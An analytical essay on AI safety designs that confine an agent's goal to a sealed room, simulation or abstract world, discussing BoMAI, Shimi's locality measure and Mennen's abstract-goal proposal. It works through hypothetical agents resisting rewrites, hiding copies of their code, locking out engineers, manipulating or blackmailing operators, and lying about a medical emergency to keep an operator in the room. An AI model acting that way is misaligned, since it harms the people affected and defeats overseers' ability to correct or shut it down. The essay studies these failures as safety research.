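# Where an AI agent's own computation sits relative to the domain its goal covers

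## The dilemma, and what is needed to follow it

An AI agent is a program that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. Much of the worry about very capable agents concerns goals that cover a large part of the world. An agent trying to cure a disease or raise a company's profits might find money, computers and political influence useful, and the people supervising it might get in its way. One family of safety proposals would limit the agent's goal to a small part of reality, such as a sealed room, or to a simulated world. Nothing outside that domain counts towards the goal, so the agent should have no reason to interfere with anything outside it, including its supervisors.

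These proposals raise the question of whether the computer that runs the agent's reasoning belongs to the part of reality that the goal covers. If it does, the goal also covers changes to the agent. If it does not, the agent can affect that part only through the wider world, which its designers wanted it to leave alone.

### The appeal of a small goal

Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims improve an agent's chances across a wide range of final goals. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gives self-preservation, acquiring resources, developing technology and self-improvement as examples. An agent with such an aim has an instrumental incentive, meaning a reason to bring something about because it serves the goal, although the goal does not name it. Ngo also points out that the thesis leads to dangerous power-seeking only in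 agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from these aims, and which keep pursuing those aims when the results become extreme, a condition that people often overlook. A goal of small enough scale might therefore be safe even in a very capable agent.

Bostrom called an earlier version of the idea "domesticity", meaning that the AI's goals limit the range of things it wants to interfere with. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 14* notes that this would combine well with physical containment, since the AI would be trapped and would not want to escape. One reader in the group objected that, by Bostrom's own account, even an AI with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could end up spreading computing equipment across the universe.

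### What the goal is about, and what the enclosure stops

Take a planner whose only goal is to maximise the output of a simulated factory. It decides which orders to send to the assembly lines, the simulation computes what happens, and a counter adds up the finished goods.

The domain is the part of the world, or the simulated or abstract world, whose state the goal is about. This planner's domain is the simulated factory. Its goal is a local goal because whether and how far the planner achieves it depends only on the state of the domain. The machine is the memory, code and computing hardware that physically carry out the planner's reasoning. A correction is any change to the agent, or shutdown of it, by the people responsible for it. For example, engineers correct the planner when they stop it halfway through a run and rewrite its code.

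A sandbox is a different concept. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents built on language models, describes it as a boundary that limits what an agent can read, write and modify. Some coding agents, for example, run each task in a separate cloud environment with its own copy of the files and restricted network access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) discusses sandboxes around individual tools or language models, and a system that launches the whole agent inside a sandbox.

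Neither kind of sandbox depends on the agent's goal. An agent whose goal is a company's worldwide profits can run in a very tight sandbox, and the factory planner can run on a computer with an open internet connection. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (Danaher 2014) describes Bostrom's distinction between capability control, which limits what an AI can do whatever its motivations, and motivation selection, which tries to give it motivations that pose no threat. Sandboxes are a form of capability control, and local goals are a form of motivation selection. If the sandbox has a hole, an agent with a worldwide goal has an obvious use for it. The hope is that the factory planner, because its goal is local, has no use for one.

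A Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, is an assumed line between an agent and its environment, across which only observations enter the agent and only actions leave it. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes a cycle in which the environment produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents a person playing a video game as close to this picture, and contrasts the player with an agent that is a physical part of its own surroundings.

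In Xu and Hubinger's cycle, the environment can change the agent's internal state only through an observation. The cycle has no step in which an engineer opens the server and edits the code. Because this picture omits the server room, where engineers make corrections, a designer who works with it can write a goal about the factory and believe that separating the planner from the factory accounts for everything.

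### Measuring how local a goal is

Adam Shimi's *Locality of goals* (2020) proposes measuring how local a goal is by how far from the system one must look to check whether the goal has been achieved. Checking "my sensor reads 23" requires looking only at the sensor, "keep the room at 23 °C" at the room, and "no death from cancer in the whole world" at the whole planet. To make this more exact, Shimi starts with a model of the world that contains the system, possibly a graph of causes and effects, and finds the smallest ball, centred on the system, that holds enough information to evaluate the goal. The goal's locality is inversely proportional to the ball's radius. Shimi presents this as a first exploration that falls well short of a formal theory.

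Part of the idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of thermostats. A basic thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, although people say it tries to keep a room warm. With different inputs and outputs, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So its goal, if it has one, concerns the state of its sensor. As the thermostat gains a camera, location data and the ability to work out the real temperature from all its inputs together, it suits fewer other jobs, and at some point it becomes reasonable to say that its goal is about the heat in this particular room.

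The other part is a classification that Shimi credits to Evan Hubinger. Given a Cartesian boundary, a goal can be about

- the environment, as most human goals are;
- the input, as with the basic thermostat and its sensor reading;
- the output, as with a robot that simply twitches;
- the internals, as with a person who wants only to feel good.

Many goals mix these. Shimi expects different failures at the two ends of the scale. A system with a goal about its input may "wirehead", which means tampering with the signal that registers success. A system with a goal about the environment may acquire the instrumental incentives Bostrom worries about, or destroy valuable things that nobody thought to mention in the goal. The factory goal is about a small, nearby part of the environment, and its designers hope to avoid both failures.

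They would have trouble confirming that they had succeeded. Xu and Hubinger express the four kinds of goal as utility functions, which assign numerical scores to environmental states, observations, actions and internal states. Xu and Hubinger argue that an agent's behaviour rarely shows which kind of goal it has. A planner that maximises factory output and one that maximises the number on its output display send the same orders until one of them finds a way to change the display.

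A commenter on Shimi's post raised a more basic difficulty, which is that the distance needed to check a goal depends on how the world is arranged. "Keep this room above 23 degrees" stops being a local goal if someone moves the room to the other side of the continent, or cuts it into four pieces and sends each to a separate galaxy. The system's memory could also be moved to the far side of the galaxy or split up. If scattered pieces of memory still count as close to the system because they are parts of it, then any goal becomes local once a piece of the system is next to whatever needs checking.

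The objection uses galaxies for effect, but it also matters for ordinary computers. A ball centred on the system always contains the system, so Shimi's measure cannot show whether the goal covers the machine. Shimi also mentions an alternative in which the ball can be centred anywhere, and locality is inversely proportional to the sum of the ball's radius and the distance from its centre to the system. The ball around the factory may or may not then include the planner's memory and processor, and two goals with the same locality score can differ in whether they cover the machine. The commenter recommended looking at the region a goal depends on instead of a single number, partly because one number cannot distinguish an agent that cares about a whole galaxy from one that cares about a single vase on its far side. "Domain" is a name for that region, and the remaining question is whether the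 machine is in it.

### The two placements

Suppose the designers draw the domain around the whole server, so that it includes the simulated factory and the planner's memory, code and processor. This is an inside placement. Writing the planner into the simulation as another piece of factory equipment would not be enough, because the physical computer running the simulation would still be outside the domain. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes an agent in this position mathematically, as an automaton (a simple abstract computer) within the state space of an environment that can simulate any algorithm. The environment's rules of change carry out every step of the automaton's operation. The automaton's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state, which is a finite piece of the environment. Rewriting such an agent changes the state of its environment.

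Now suppose instead that the domain is the simulated factory alone and the planner runs on a separate computer down the hall, sending orders over a cable. This is an outside placement. Take an action that affects the planner itself, such as blocking a rewrite, and follow its effects. With square brackets for the edge of the domain, the two causal chains are:

Inside: [ action → machine → orders → factory output ]

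Outside: action → machine → [ orders → factory output ]

The links are the same and in the same order, and only the bracket has moved.

An example with invented numbers shows what this means for corrections. If the planner keeps running unchanged, the factory's output is 100 units. If the engineers rewrite the planner midway, the new version has different priorities and output is 40. The chance of a rewrite is 0.2. The planner could prevent the rewrite with certainty, but doing so would reduce output by 1 unit. The table gives the expected result of each option.

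| | Rewrite would come before output is counted | Rewrite would come after output is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Planner leaves the engineers alone | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 | 100 |
| Planner prevents the rewrite | 100 − 1 = 99 | 100 − 1 = 99 |

In the first column, prevention adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 to expected output and subtracts 1, a net gain of 11, so a planner that maximises expected output will choose it. In the second column, prevention only reduces expected output by 1.

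This sum doesn't depend on where the machine is located. It includes the 12 because the machine influences the domain. A rewritten planner sends different orders, which reduce output. If the planner instead handed over a complete schedule at the start of the run and the factory followed it to the end, the 12 would disappear. A rewrite midway would then change nothing, and preventing it would be a waste, whichever side of the bracket the machine was on.

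The planner in this example places no value on survival as such. If the rewrite were an upgrade that raised output to 130, leaving the engineers alone would give 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 130 = 106, which beats prevention. Persuading them to guarantee the rewrite would give 130, so the planner would gain up to 24 more by influencing its overseers toward the rewrite than by leaving them alone.

In general, the planner gains by preventing a rewrite when the chance of the rewrite, multiplied by the output that would be lost, exceeds the output needed to prevent it. If a rewrite would reduce output by 60 units and preventing it takes 1, any chance above one in sixty is enough. A sandbox increases the output needed for prevention. If that rises above 12 units, the planner leaves the engineers alone for as long as the sandbox holds. Making the goal local changes none of the three quantities, since the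 lost output is factory output and falls entirely within the domain. A local goal does have the benefit of removing any reason to affect the outside world for its own sake, but the planner still has a reason to act there to prevent a rewrite of the machine it runs on.

### What each placement adds

If the machine is inside the domain, the goal can apply to it directly. Suppose the designers score the state of the whole domain and deduct points for electricity use. The planner's own processor uses electricity, so a change to the processor changes the score even if the orders stay the same. The planner can also rearrange the machine. It could raise output by rewriting its own search procedure or taking over memory from another program on the server, which is self-modification, a change to the agent that results from its own actions. It could also overwrite the part of the server's memory that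 stores the count of finished goods. That edit changes the state of the domain too, and unless the designers have written the goal very carefully, it scores as well as real production. The advantage of this arrangement is that what the planner needs is within the domain, and if nobody can reach in until the output has been counted, the second column of the table applies. This makes it attractive to seal an agent in a room with its computer.

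If the machine running the planner is outside the goal's domain, the goal gives that machine no weight. But the planner can affect the factory only through the server room, so the 12 units give it a reason to act there. It might hide a copy of its code on another computer, lock the engineers out of their accounts, or persuade them that the rewrite is a bad idea. The local goal was appealing because it is indifferent to the outside world, but that indifference is now also a disadvantage, because harm done outside the factory doesn't reduce factory output.

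Stuart Armstrong ran into this while working on AIs with goals about virtual worlds. In *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* he recalls an earlier design, in which the AI looks for the best action that a particular computer, machine A, could calculate, and also knows that it is machine A. He had hoped that such an AI would decline to modify itself, since it might then no longer be machine A. He concluded that the design fails, because an AI that resolves not to modify itself also resolves to stop others from modifying it. An AI whose goal was about a virtual world would then have preferences about the real world, and might set aside part of itself to manipulate the real world.

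The goal gives the planner a reason to protect only some features of its machine. Another commenter on Shimi's post explained the general pattern using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off one part of the world from the rest so that only a summary gets through. A goal about things beyond the blanket gives a reason to control only that summary. For the factory planner, the summary is the stream of orders. Engineers can repaint the server or move it to another building without changing the planner's expected score, as long as the orders keep coming and stay as good. But a correction is usually an attempt to change the orders, which the planner does have a reason to control.

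The second column of the table suggests a limit in time instead. Shimi's ball extends into the past and future if the model of the world includes time, so a goal can be local in space and still stretch over years. If the factory runs indefinitely and all of its output counts, the counting never ends, so no rewrite can come after it. Limiting the goal to the agent's own actions or internal states does not solve this. Xu and Hubinger describe an agent that maximises the total approval it will ever receive for its actions. It avoids shutdown because it would lose later approval.

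All of this arithmetic assumes that the planner considers preventing the rewrite. To do that, its world-model (its account of how its actions lead to outcomes) has to include the server and the engineers, and it has to treat interfering with them as an option. In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader compared two systems with the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. One system thinks about the proof, while the other seizes power, converts the galaxy into a supercomputer and then thinks about the proof. The goal is purely mathematical, and all the damage comes from what the second system does to get a better computer.

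Ngo doubts that training would produce the second system. If an AI solves mathematics problems in training and never has a chance to seize resources, it may learn the goal of solving problems by thinking about them. He compares this to wanting to put a cup on a table. If that somehow required bringing about world peace first, he would give up on the cup. For a task like managing a specific factory, he finds the modest reading of the goal more natural, though he is quite uncertain which reading training would produce by default. If he is right, many factory planners would never work out the 12. They would be safe because of a limit on the means they consider, which designers don't provide by restricting only the subject of the goal.

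## The case for putting the computer inside the domain

Sealing the factory planner in a room with its computer until the counting is over would leave it no reason to prevent a rewrite.

The forum post *AI that doesn’t want to get out* is an early, informal version of this idea. It describes a building stocked with fuel, disks holding everything people have learned in five thousand years, and raw material for computing hardware. The AI has one week to invent a cure for AIDS. It may do almost anything within a volume of ten thousand cubic metres, and nothing outside that volume belongs to it. It delivers its answer as a paper book containing no computer code. It may release waste heat, but only evenly, so that the heat can't carry a message or cause an explosion. When the week is up, it must shut down, leaving a chamber with the book, breathable air and a button that starts another session.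 Overall, it should leave the world as it would have been if it had spent the week in another universe.

All of these limits are instructions in the AI's goal, and commenters doubted that anyone could make them exact. One pointed out that every object with mass pulls on every other object, so forbidding all outside effects amounts to telling the AI not to exist. Another thought the design was safe but that the AI probably wouldn't cure AIDS. A third expected outsiders to try to break in, and someone replied that the intruders would be to blame when the AI turned their remains into nanomachines.

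That reply makes the AI harder to correct. Under the rules, the AI must let nothing in if it can help it, and that includes an engineer who arrives on the third day to fix a fault. This AI's goal directly requires keeping engineers out, whereas the factory planner had only an instrumental incentive to do so. The AI can also build itself new hardware from the material in the building, so the rule about shutting down has to keep working through a week of self-modification.

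### A sealed room with an operator in it

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a much more detailed design for putting the computer inside the domain. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), relies on physical walls and the timing of rewards, whereas the forum design relied on instructions.

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns to choose actions that bring high reward. The reward is a number people use to express how satisfied they are with the agent's work. Cohen and colleagues worry that a capable enough reinforcement learner would get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies the reward and neutralising anyone who might interfere.

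The computer running BoMAI stands in a room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. The steps are grouped into episodes, and BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. The room has one door. When someone presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of zero for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit.

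The domain here is the room for the length of one episode, and the machine is in it. The argument that BoMAI has no use for power over the outside world takes four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise its reward for the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
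4. So affecting the outside world in any particular way doesn't help BoMAI get reward.

Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. They write that any power BoMAI would seek is "bounded in scope to within the box". The box contains a person, though, and if BoMAI can talk that operator into giving full marks for poor work, it has a reason to do so. The operator is there not for safety but to judge tasks that no program can score, such as constructing a good argument or proposing a research agenda.

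Step 2 depends on engineering, and the paper includes a design for the box. The operator works inside a glass room. A near-vacuum surrounds the room, followed by a concrete shell, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete shell with a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues think the operator's job is much less dangerous than coal mining. They also consider whether the operator could signal to the outside through sound, gravitational waves or the tiny number of neutrinos that a human body blocks.

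BoMAI's computer is inside the domain because it sits in the wall of the inner concrete shell. This placement lets the operator, the only person there, see the screen but not take the machine apart.

### Rewards "set in silicon"

Step 3 is the weak point in the four-step argument, as Cohen and colleagues themselves point out. They first say that the rewards are set in stone by the time the door opens, then correct this to "set in silicon". *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer follow-up, calls silicon "a famously mutable substrate". The operator's number is stored in a memory cell, and someone could change that cell later.

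BoMAI has to learn what its reward depends on. It considers an enormous collection of candidate world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. It gives each candidate a starting probability, called a prior, and raises or lowers it according to how well the candidate predicts. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable world-model and plans with it.

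Two of these candidates cause the trouble. Under the operator hypothesis, the reward for a step is the number the operator types. Under the memory hypothesis, it is the number that a certain memory cell holds at some later date, such as a year after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with that cell, the two hypotheses have made the same predictions, so BoMAI cannot choose between them from experience.

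They lead to very different actions, though. If BoMAI plans with the memory hypothesis, it might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that eventually overwrites the cell with the maximum value. The plan runs through the outside world, where people might notice and stop it, so BoMAI again has a reason to influence what happens there. Even if the walls are perfect and the episode ends on time, BoMAI will still have a stake in the future if it believes its reward depends on what happens then.

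Cohen and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that BoMAI's actions can't influence its rewards through the outside world. But they conclude that a reassuring diagram of the real situation doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave safely, because the agent acts on its own world-model.

### Making the outside world costly to model

The proposed remedy is to set the priors so that BoMAI favours the operator hypothesis from the start. Each candidate world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes its predictions on an output tape. It also has two work tapes, one unlimited and the other with only ℓ cells.

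During an episode, the Turing machine can't move along the unlimited tape, so any further computation has to fit in the ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape without restriction, but it can't output rewards.

This suits the operator hypothesis, because a world-model only has to track the room during the episode to predict what the operator will type, and the room has a limited number of possible states. The model can leave the rest of the world frozen until the episode ends, then use the unlimited tape to work out what happened outside in the meantime. An agent that plans with such a model has no reason to try to influence the outside world during an episode, because nothing happens there in the model.

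The memory hypothesis has to output a reward during the episode, but that reward depends on events after the door opens. During the episode, the Turing machine must therefore compute what the operator will do after leaving and what will happen to the memory cell, while also keeping track of the room, all within the short tape. This should require a larger ℓ.

Cohen and colleagues then penalize a large ℓ by setting the prior of each world-model proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, each extra cell halves the prior. Suppose the memory hypothesis needs ten more cells than the operator hypothesis and the two are otherwise equal. BoMAI then starts out treating the operator hypothesis as 2^10, or 1,024, times more probable. The ratio stays the same as long as both make the same predictions.

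The two hypotheses might not be otherwise equal, because the prior also depends on which Turing machine is doing the predicting. Suppose this gives the memory hypothesis a hypothetical 5,000-fold advantage. With β at 0.5, its ten extra cells divide its prior by 2^10, or 1,024, so it would still be about five times more probable, and BoMAI would plan with it. With β at 0.25, the ten cells divide the prior by 4^10, or 1,048,576, and the operator hypothesis would be about 210 times more probable.

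A smaller β is therefore safer, but it slows learning because the penalty applies to every world-model, including good models of the room. If an accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, offsetting the penalty takes 1,000 bits of evidence when β is 0.5 (a factor of 2^1,000) and 2,000 bits when β is 0.25 (a factor of 4^1,000).

The 2021 paper changes how memory is counted. A Turing machine can store information in its internal states as well as on its tapes, but the original formula penalized only ℓ, the number of cells on the short tape. The new formula penalizes ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of internal states. Doubling the number of states now adds the same penalty as one more cell, so having 1,024 times as many states is equivalent to having ten more cells. Without this change, a world-model could have stored its description of the outside world in its internal states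 and avoided the memory penalty.

### The assumption and the theorem

All of this works only if modelling the outside world takes extra memory. Cohen and colleagues make this a formal premise, the Space Requirements Assumption, which uses "benign" in a technical sense. A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts match some real-world quantity, whatever actions BoMAI takes, and that quantity doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the current episode. The number the operator types is such a quantity, but the number in a memory cell a year later isn't if BoMAI's actions could lead someone to change it. Under this assumption, any non-benign world-model that predicts accurately enough given how BoMAI actually behaves uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment.

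As evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at agents on a public leaderboard for simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. These networks were generally larger for larger environments. The network for a pendulum task with three state variables had a layer 8 units wide, while the one for a walking task with 24 had a layer 1,600 units wide.

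This is weak support, because an easier walking task also had 24 state variables but its network was only 400 units wide, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its size. The comparison is also between different environments, while the assumption is about one room with and without the world around it. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter, and they suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

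Given the assumption, they prove what they call the Eventual Benignity theorem:

lim(β→0) P(from some episode onward, every world-model BoMAI plans with is benign) = 1

Designers can make this probability as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough β. The proof combines three facts. After enough episodes, the world-model that BoMAI picks predicts accurately, given how BoMAI behaves. With a small enough β, it also very probably uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate model. By the assumption, an accurate world-model that isn't benign would have to use more memory than that, so the one BoMAI picks is very probably benign.

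They also prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor, who is not the operator, chooses BoMAI's actions for a whole episode when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it, and this happens less and less often. In the discussion thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen 2019), Cohen explains that BoMAI doesn't explore by itself because an agent curious enough to learn everything it needed would have to try killing everyone to check whether that brought a high reward.

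### Before the limit

The theorem doesn't specify the episode after which BoMAI is safe, and it doesn't limit how much trouble can occur before then. This problem comes up several times in the thread where Cohen invited criticism of an early draft. That draft penalised slow world-models rather than memory-intensive ones, but some of the objections apply to both versions.

One commenter argued that a theorem about behaviour in the limit didn't need special treatment of memory. Each time BoMAI acts on a plan to corrupt its memory, the true and false hypotheses predict different results and the false one loses credibility, so BoMAI can make this mistake only a finite number of times. Cohen accepted the logic but said he wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous behaviour along the way. The commenter thought the theorem fell short of this stronger aim, and wasn't convinced that the design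 met it either, since many other things similar to memory could cause trouble. This seems right, because a guarantee of only finitely many bad episodes offers little protection if a single one could be catastrophic.

Wei Dai won the largest of Cohen's prizes for comments by describing one way that early episodes could go wrong. The most probable world-model might be a program that simulates intelligent aliens. The aliens would predict the operator accurately until BoMAI relied on them, then change their predictions to steer its behaviour. Cohen replied that simulating aliens who run a prediction method is slower than running the method directly, so the draft's penalty on slowness should rule out such programs. Dai answered that the program containing the aliens might be shorter, which would count in its favour. In a related exchange, Cohen put the chance that such programs would dominate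 under the draft's prior at about one in five, and conceded that this was very high.

The published design replaced that prior, but the replacement may not solve the problem. It penalizes memory use during episodes but lets a world-model compute without limit between them. Simulated aliens could presumably do most of their thinking between episodes and carry only their conclusions into the short tape.

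Cohen and colleagues give an informal argument, which they describe as hand-waving, for expecting BoMAI to be safe from early on. Its experience will quickly suggest that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor can reinforce this lesson. BoMAI should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there.

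The algorithm is also far from runnable. The theorems hold only if the true environment is among the candidate world-models, so BoMAI has to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers of practical systems can adapt the idea, as designers of game-playing programs adapted minimax, which is impractical in its pure form.

Finally, "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, as it says all results in computer science do. The assumption is usually harmless, but here the computer is part of the domain, and the danger the paper set out to remove was a plan to tamper with it. The paper's theorem shows that its agent, BoMAI, eventually has no motive to arrange such tampering, but it doesn't cover what happens if someone tampers with the computer anyway.

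### The person in the box

Even a perfect box leaves BoMAI with an incentive to manipulate the operator. Dai objected to the draft calling an agent "benign" when it would hack the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. He also pointed out that an operator might leave the room with persuasive bad ideas and spread them, even though BoMAI never aimed at this.

Cohen considered a catastrophe of this kind unlikely, because BoMAI's goal gives it no incentive to cause one, and surprising outcomes are much less likely without an incentive. If operators did come out hypnotised, designers could change the setup, for example by having a second person watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of trouble. Dai answered that trying one fix after another makes useful answers more likely, but also gives BoMAI more chances to find a form of manipulation that does lasting damage outside.

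Another commenter thought the design was safe because the operator is easy to persuade. BoMAI will never do anything harder than the easiest route to full reward, so it has no need to break out of the box while persuading the operator is easy. An operator who is harder to persuade would make breaking out more attractive. Cohen disagreed, saying the design is safe because BoMAI has no instrumental goals in the outside world, which is true if and only if the box is secure. The same commenter wasn't willing to trust any box to hold a superintelligent AI, which might understand physics better than its designers do.

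Cohen and colleagues treat blackmail as a more serious concern than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, since it doesn't care about the outside world. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This reply is reasonable if the operator recognises the threat, but they also say that the operator might serve as BoMAI's agent without knowing it.

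BoMAI's design also limits its usefulness. Paul Christiano, another prize-winner in the thread, observed that BoMAI produces answers that look good to a human, which may not be good answers. Cohen suggested using it repeatedly. A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside, and return better able to judge the next one. According to the paper, operators could also spend an episode asking for the best argument that a proposal will fail.

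### Correction between episodes and during them

Cohen and colleagues set out to prevent ambition, and their theorems aren't about correction. What follows is an inference from their design.

Engineers should be able to do almost anything between episodes. If they decide to replace BoMAI's code after the operator leaves, BoMAI has no reason to resist or encourage the change, because the rewards for the finished episode have already been given and it gives no weight to those of the next one. The factory planner, by contrast, would have gained by persuading its overseers to install an upgrade.

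This holds only while BoMAI plans with a benign world-model. Under the memory hypothesis, its reward depends on what happens to the machine after the episode, so a rewrite that wiped the wrong memory cell would reduce that reward. Some corrections could also push BoMAI towards that hypothesis. If the engineers find that an operator has been too generous and edit the stored rewards, the record will differ from what the operator typed. A version of the memory hypothesis that predicted the edit will then fit the record better than the operator hypothesis does. It might not take many edits to outweigh the operator hypothesis's prior advantage of 1,024 to 1. Replacing BoMAI would be safer than adjusting its records.

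During an episode, the operator can't reach the hardware, and nobody else can get in without opening the door, which ends the episode. So the only way to correct BoMAI during an episode is to end it, and BoMAI has a reason to prevent that. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.9 for each. If the operator walks out after step 5, BoMAI loses an expected reward of 15 × 0.9 = 13.5.

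Dai gave an example of what this could lead to. An operator describes some symptoms to BoMAI and asks whether they need emergency treatment. They do, but BoMAI answers no, because an operator who heard yes would leave and BoMAI would get no reward for the remaining steps.

A commenter suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode at any time, and Cohen agreed that entering it could also end the episode. BoMAI would then gain nothing by keeping the operator in the room after the reward was entered. But an operator who noticed something wrong would probably want to leave without entering a reward, and BoMAI would still have an incentive to prevent that. Designers could perhaps set the reward for leaving early to whatever BoMAI expected to receive by continuing, but BoMAI would then have less incentive to do the task well.

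Shorter episodes reduce what BoMAI can lose by being stopped and give engineers more frequent chances to change it. But they limit the work it can do, since the operator has to judge the results before the door opens. One commenter expected the owners of such a system to have a strong incentive to disable the safety measures and run it continuously in the real world. Cohen replied that they wouldn't if they believed this would wipe out humanity, and that the incentive to try a dangerous AI would exist whether or not anyone built BoMAI.

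## The case for a goal about an abstract world

People can change what a memory cell holds, which is a problem for BoMAI's safety argument. In a 2018 forum post, Alex Mennen proposed giving an AI a goal that no change to any physical computer could affect.

Mennen gives two descriptions of an AI that tries to bring about some result in a toy world, a simplified world simulated on a computer. In the first, the AI is a physical program trying to put the physical computer that runs the toy world into a certain state. If it is clever enough, it might hack into other computers to get more processing power. In the second, the AI is an abstract computational process trying to achieve something in another abstract process. Our world doesn't matter to it, because changing what runs on physical computers has no effect on an abstract process. Mennen thinks AIs that fit the second description better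 are generally safer, and that steering development towards them could help delay dangerous AI.

Multiplication works in a similar way. If a faulty calculator shows 7 × 8 as 57, the product is still 56, and someone who wanted a larger product would gain nothing by tampering with the calculator.

A designer could think of the simulated factory like this too. Let s_t be the complete state of the factory at step t and a_t the order that the planner sends at that step. The factory's rules are a function f, and the planner is another function, π:

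a_t = π(s_t)

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

These equations and the starting state determine how many finished goods there are at step 1,000, whether or not anyone runs the simulation. People run it to find out the number. If someone alters the computer, it may print a different number, but it will no longer be simulating this factory.

### Why neither placement seems to apply

The physical machine is outside the domain here, as it is in an outside placement. The difference is its position in the causal chain:

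Outside: action → machine → [ orders → factory output ]

Abstract: [ orders → factory output ] → machine → printout

In the abstract version, the machine is causally downstream of the factory output, because people built it to follow the calculation. Nothing that happens to the machine can affect the output, so the planner has no reason to protect the machine.

In the earlier example, a rewrite midway through the run cut output from 100 units to 40, so the planner gained by preventing it. On Mennen's second description, a rewrite only means that the computer switches from following one planner to another. The original planner, as a mathematical function, still produces 100 units. Engineers could therefore stop, edit or delete the program without giving it a reason to resist. This is an inference from the proposal, since Mennen was mainly concerned with AIs taking over computers, but it would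 improve on BoMAI, which has a reason to keep its operator from leaving early.

In the comments, Mennen gave a fuller version in which the small abstract world also contains the AI, running on idealised hardware. That hardware is inside the domain, so the AI might modify itself by rebuilding the hardware from the abstract world's materials. The engineers could still change the physical copy, because they don't exist in the abstract world.

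### What a bigger computer would be worth

One commenter asked why such an AI wouldn't still want more computing power. It could use the extra power for its own reasoning, which would leave the toy world unchanged, and probably find a better plan.

Suppose the planner has time to compare 1,000 schedules, and the best of them yields 100 units. With ten times the computing power, it could compare 10,000 schedules and find one that yields 115. The commenter's AI would have 15 units to gain by taking over another computer. Mennen answers that a planner comparing 10,000 schedules is a different function. If the AI manipulated people into running that function, they would see a simulation with an output of 115, but the original function would still produce 100.

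The commenter found this fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. Mennen replied that the abstract world contains no human spectators to manipulate and no extra computers to take. An AI in that world would waste computation by trying to manipulate spectators, so it would discard the strategy, and an accurate simulation of that AI would do the same. The commenter found this explanation clearer but wasn't sure which of their own beliefs it had changed.

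Mennen's reply works for the agent Mennen describes, but an abstract goal isn't enough to produce that agent, which also has to regard itself as a fixed function. The imagined system that took over the galaxy to prove the Riemann hypothesis had an abstract goal too, but it regarded itself as the physical device that would produce the proof, and a bigger device could produce it sooner.

So the designers would have to make two things abstract: what the goal is about, and what the agent counts as its own action. The commenter thought the second would be very hard, because the AI must want the result of running itself unmodified and without extra computing power. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to do it. Armstrong's design asked for something similar, but its AI identified with a particular computer and so had a reason to protect it. Mennen's agent avoids having such a reason only if it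 identifies with the calculation instead.

### Bringing designs back

An AI whose goal covers only a toy world could still do useful engineering for the real one. Mennen suggests making the toy world's physics and materials similar enough to real ones that a design that works well there should also work here. People would try out the AI's design. If it failed, they would look for the difference in physics that explained the failure, correct the toy world and try again. Mennen acknowledges that such an AI couldn't work out how to prevent other people from building a dangerous AI, because that requires reasoning about the real world.

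The commenter who raised the question of computing power also doubted that anyone could build an accurate enough virtual world. Human designers use common sense to respect many constraints that they can't easily put into words, and which wouldn't automatically carry over to the virtual world. For instance, an AI designing a stamping press might not consider that someone has to stand next to it all day. Mennen agreed that this would probably limit the approach's uses, but thought many engineering tasks need no more explicit knowledge of physics than people already have.

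Mennen's own main worry was that an AI whose goal covers only the toy world might produce a design containing an agent that pursues goals in the real one. Suppose people ask for a better control system for the factory, and the AI designs a controller that first works out what sort of world it is in. In the toy world, the controller learns the toy physics and runs the factory sensibly, so it passes every test there. When people build it in the real world, it discovers people it can manipulate and computers it can hack.

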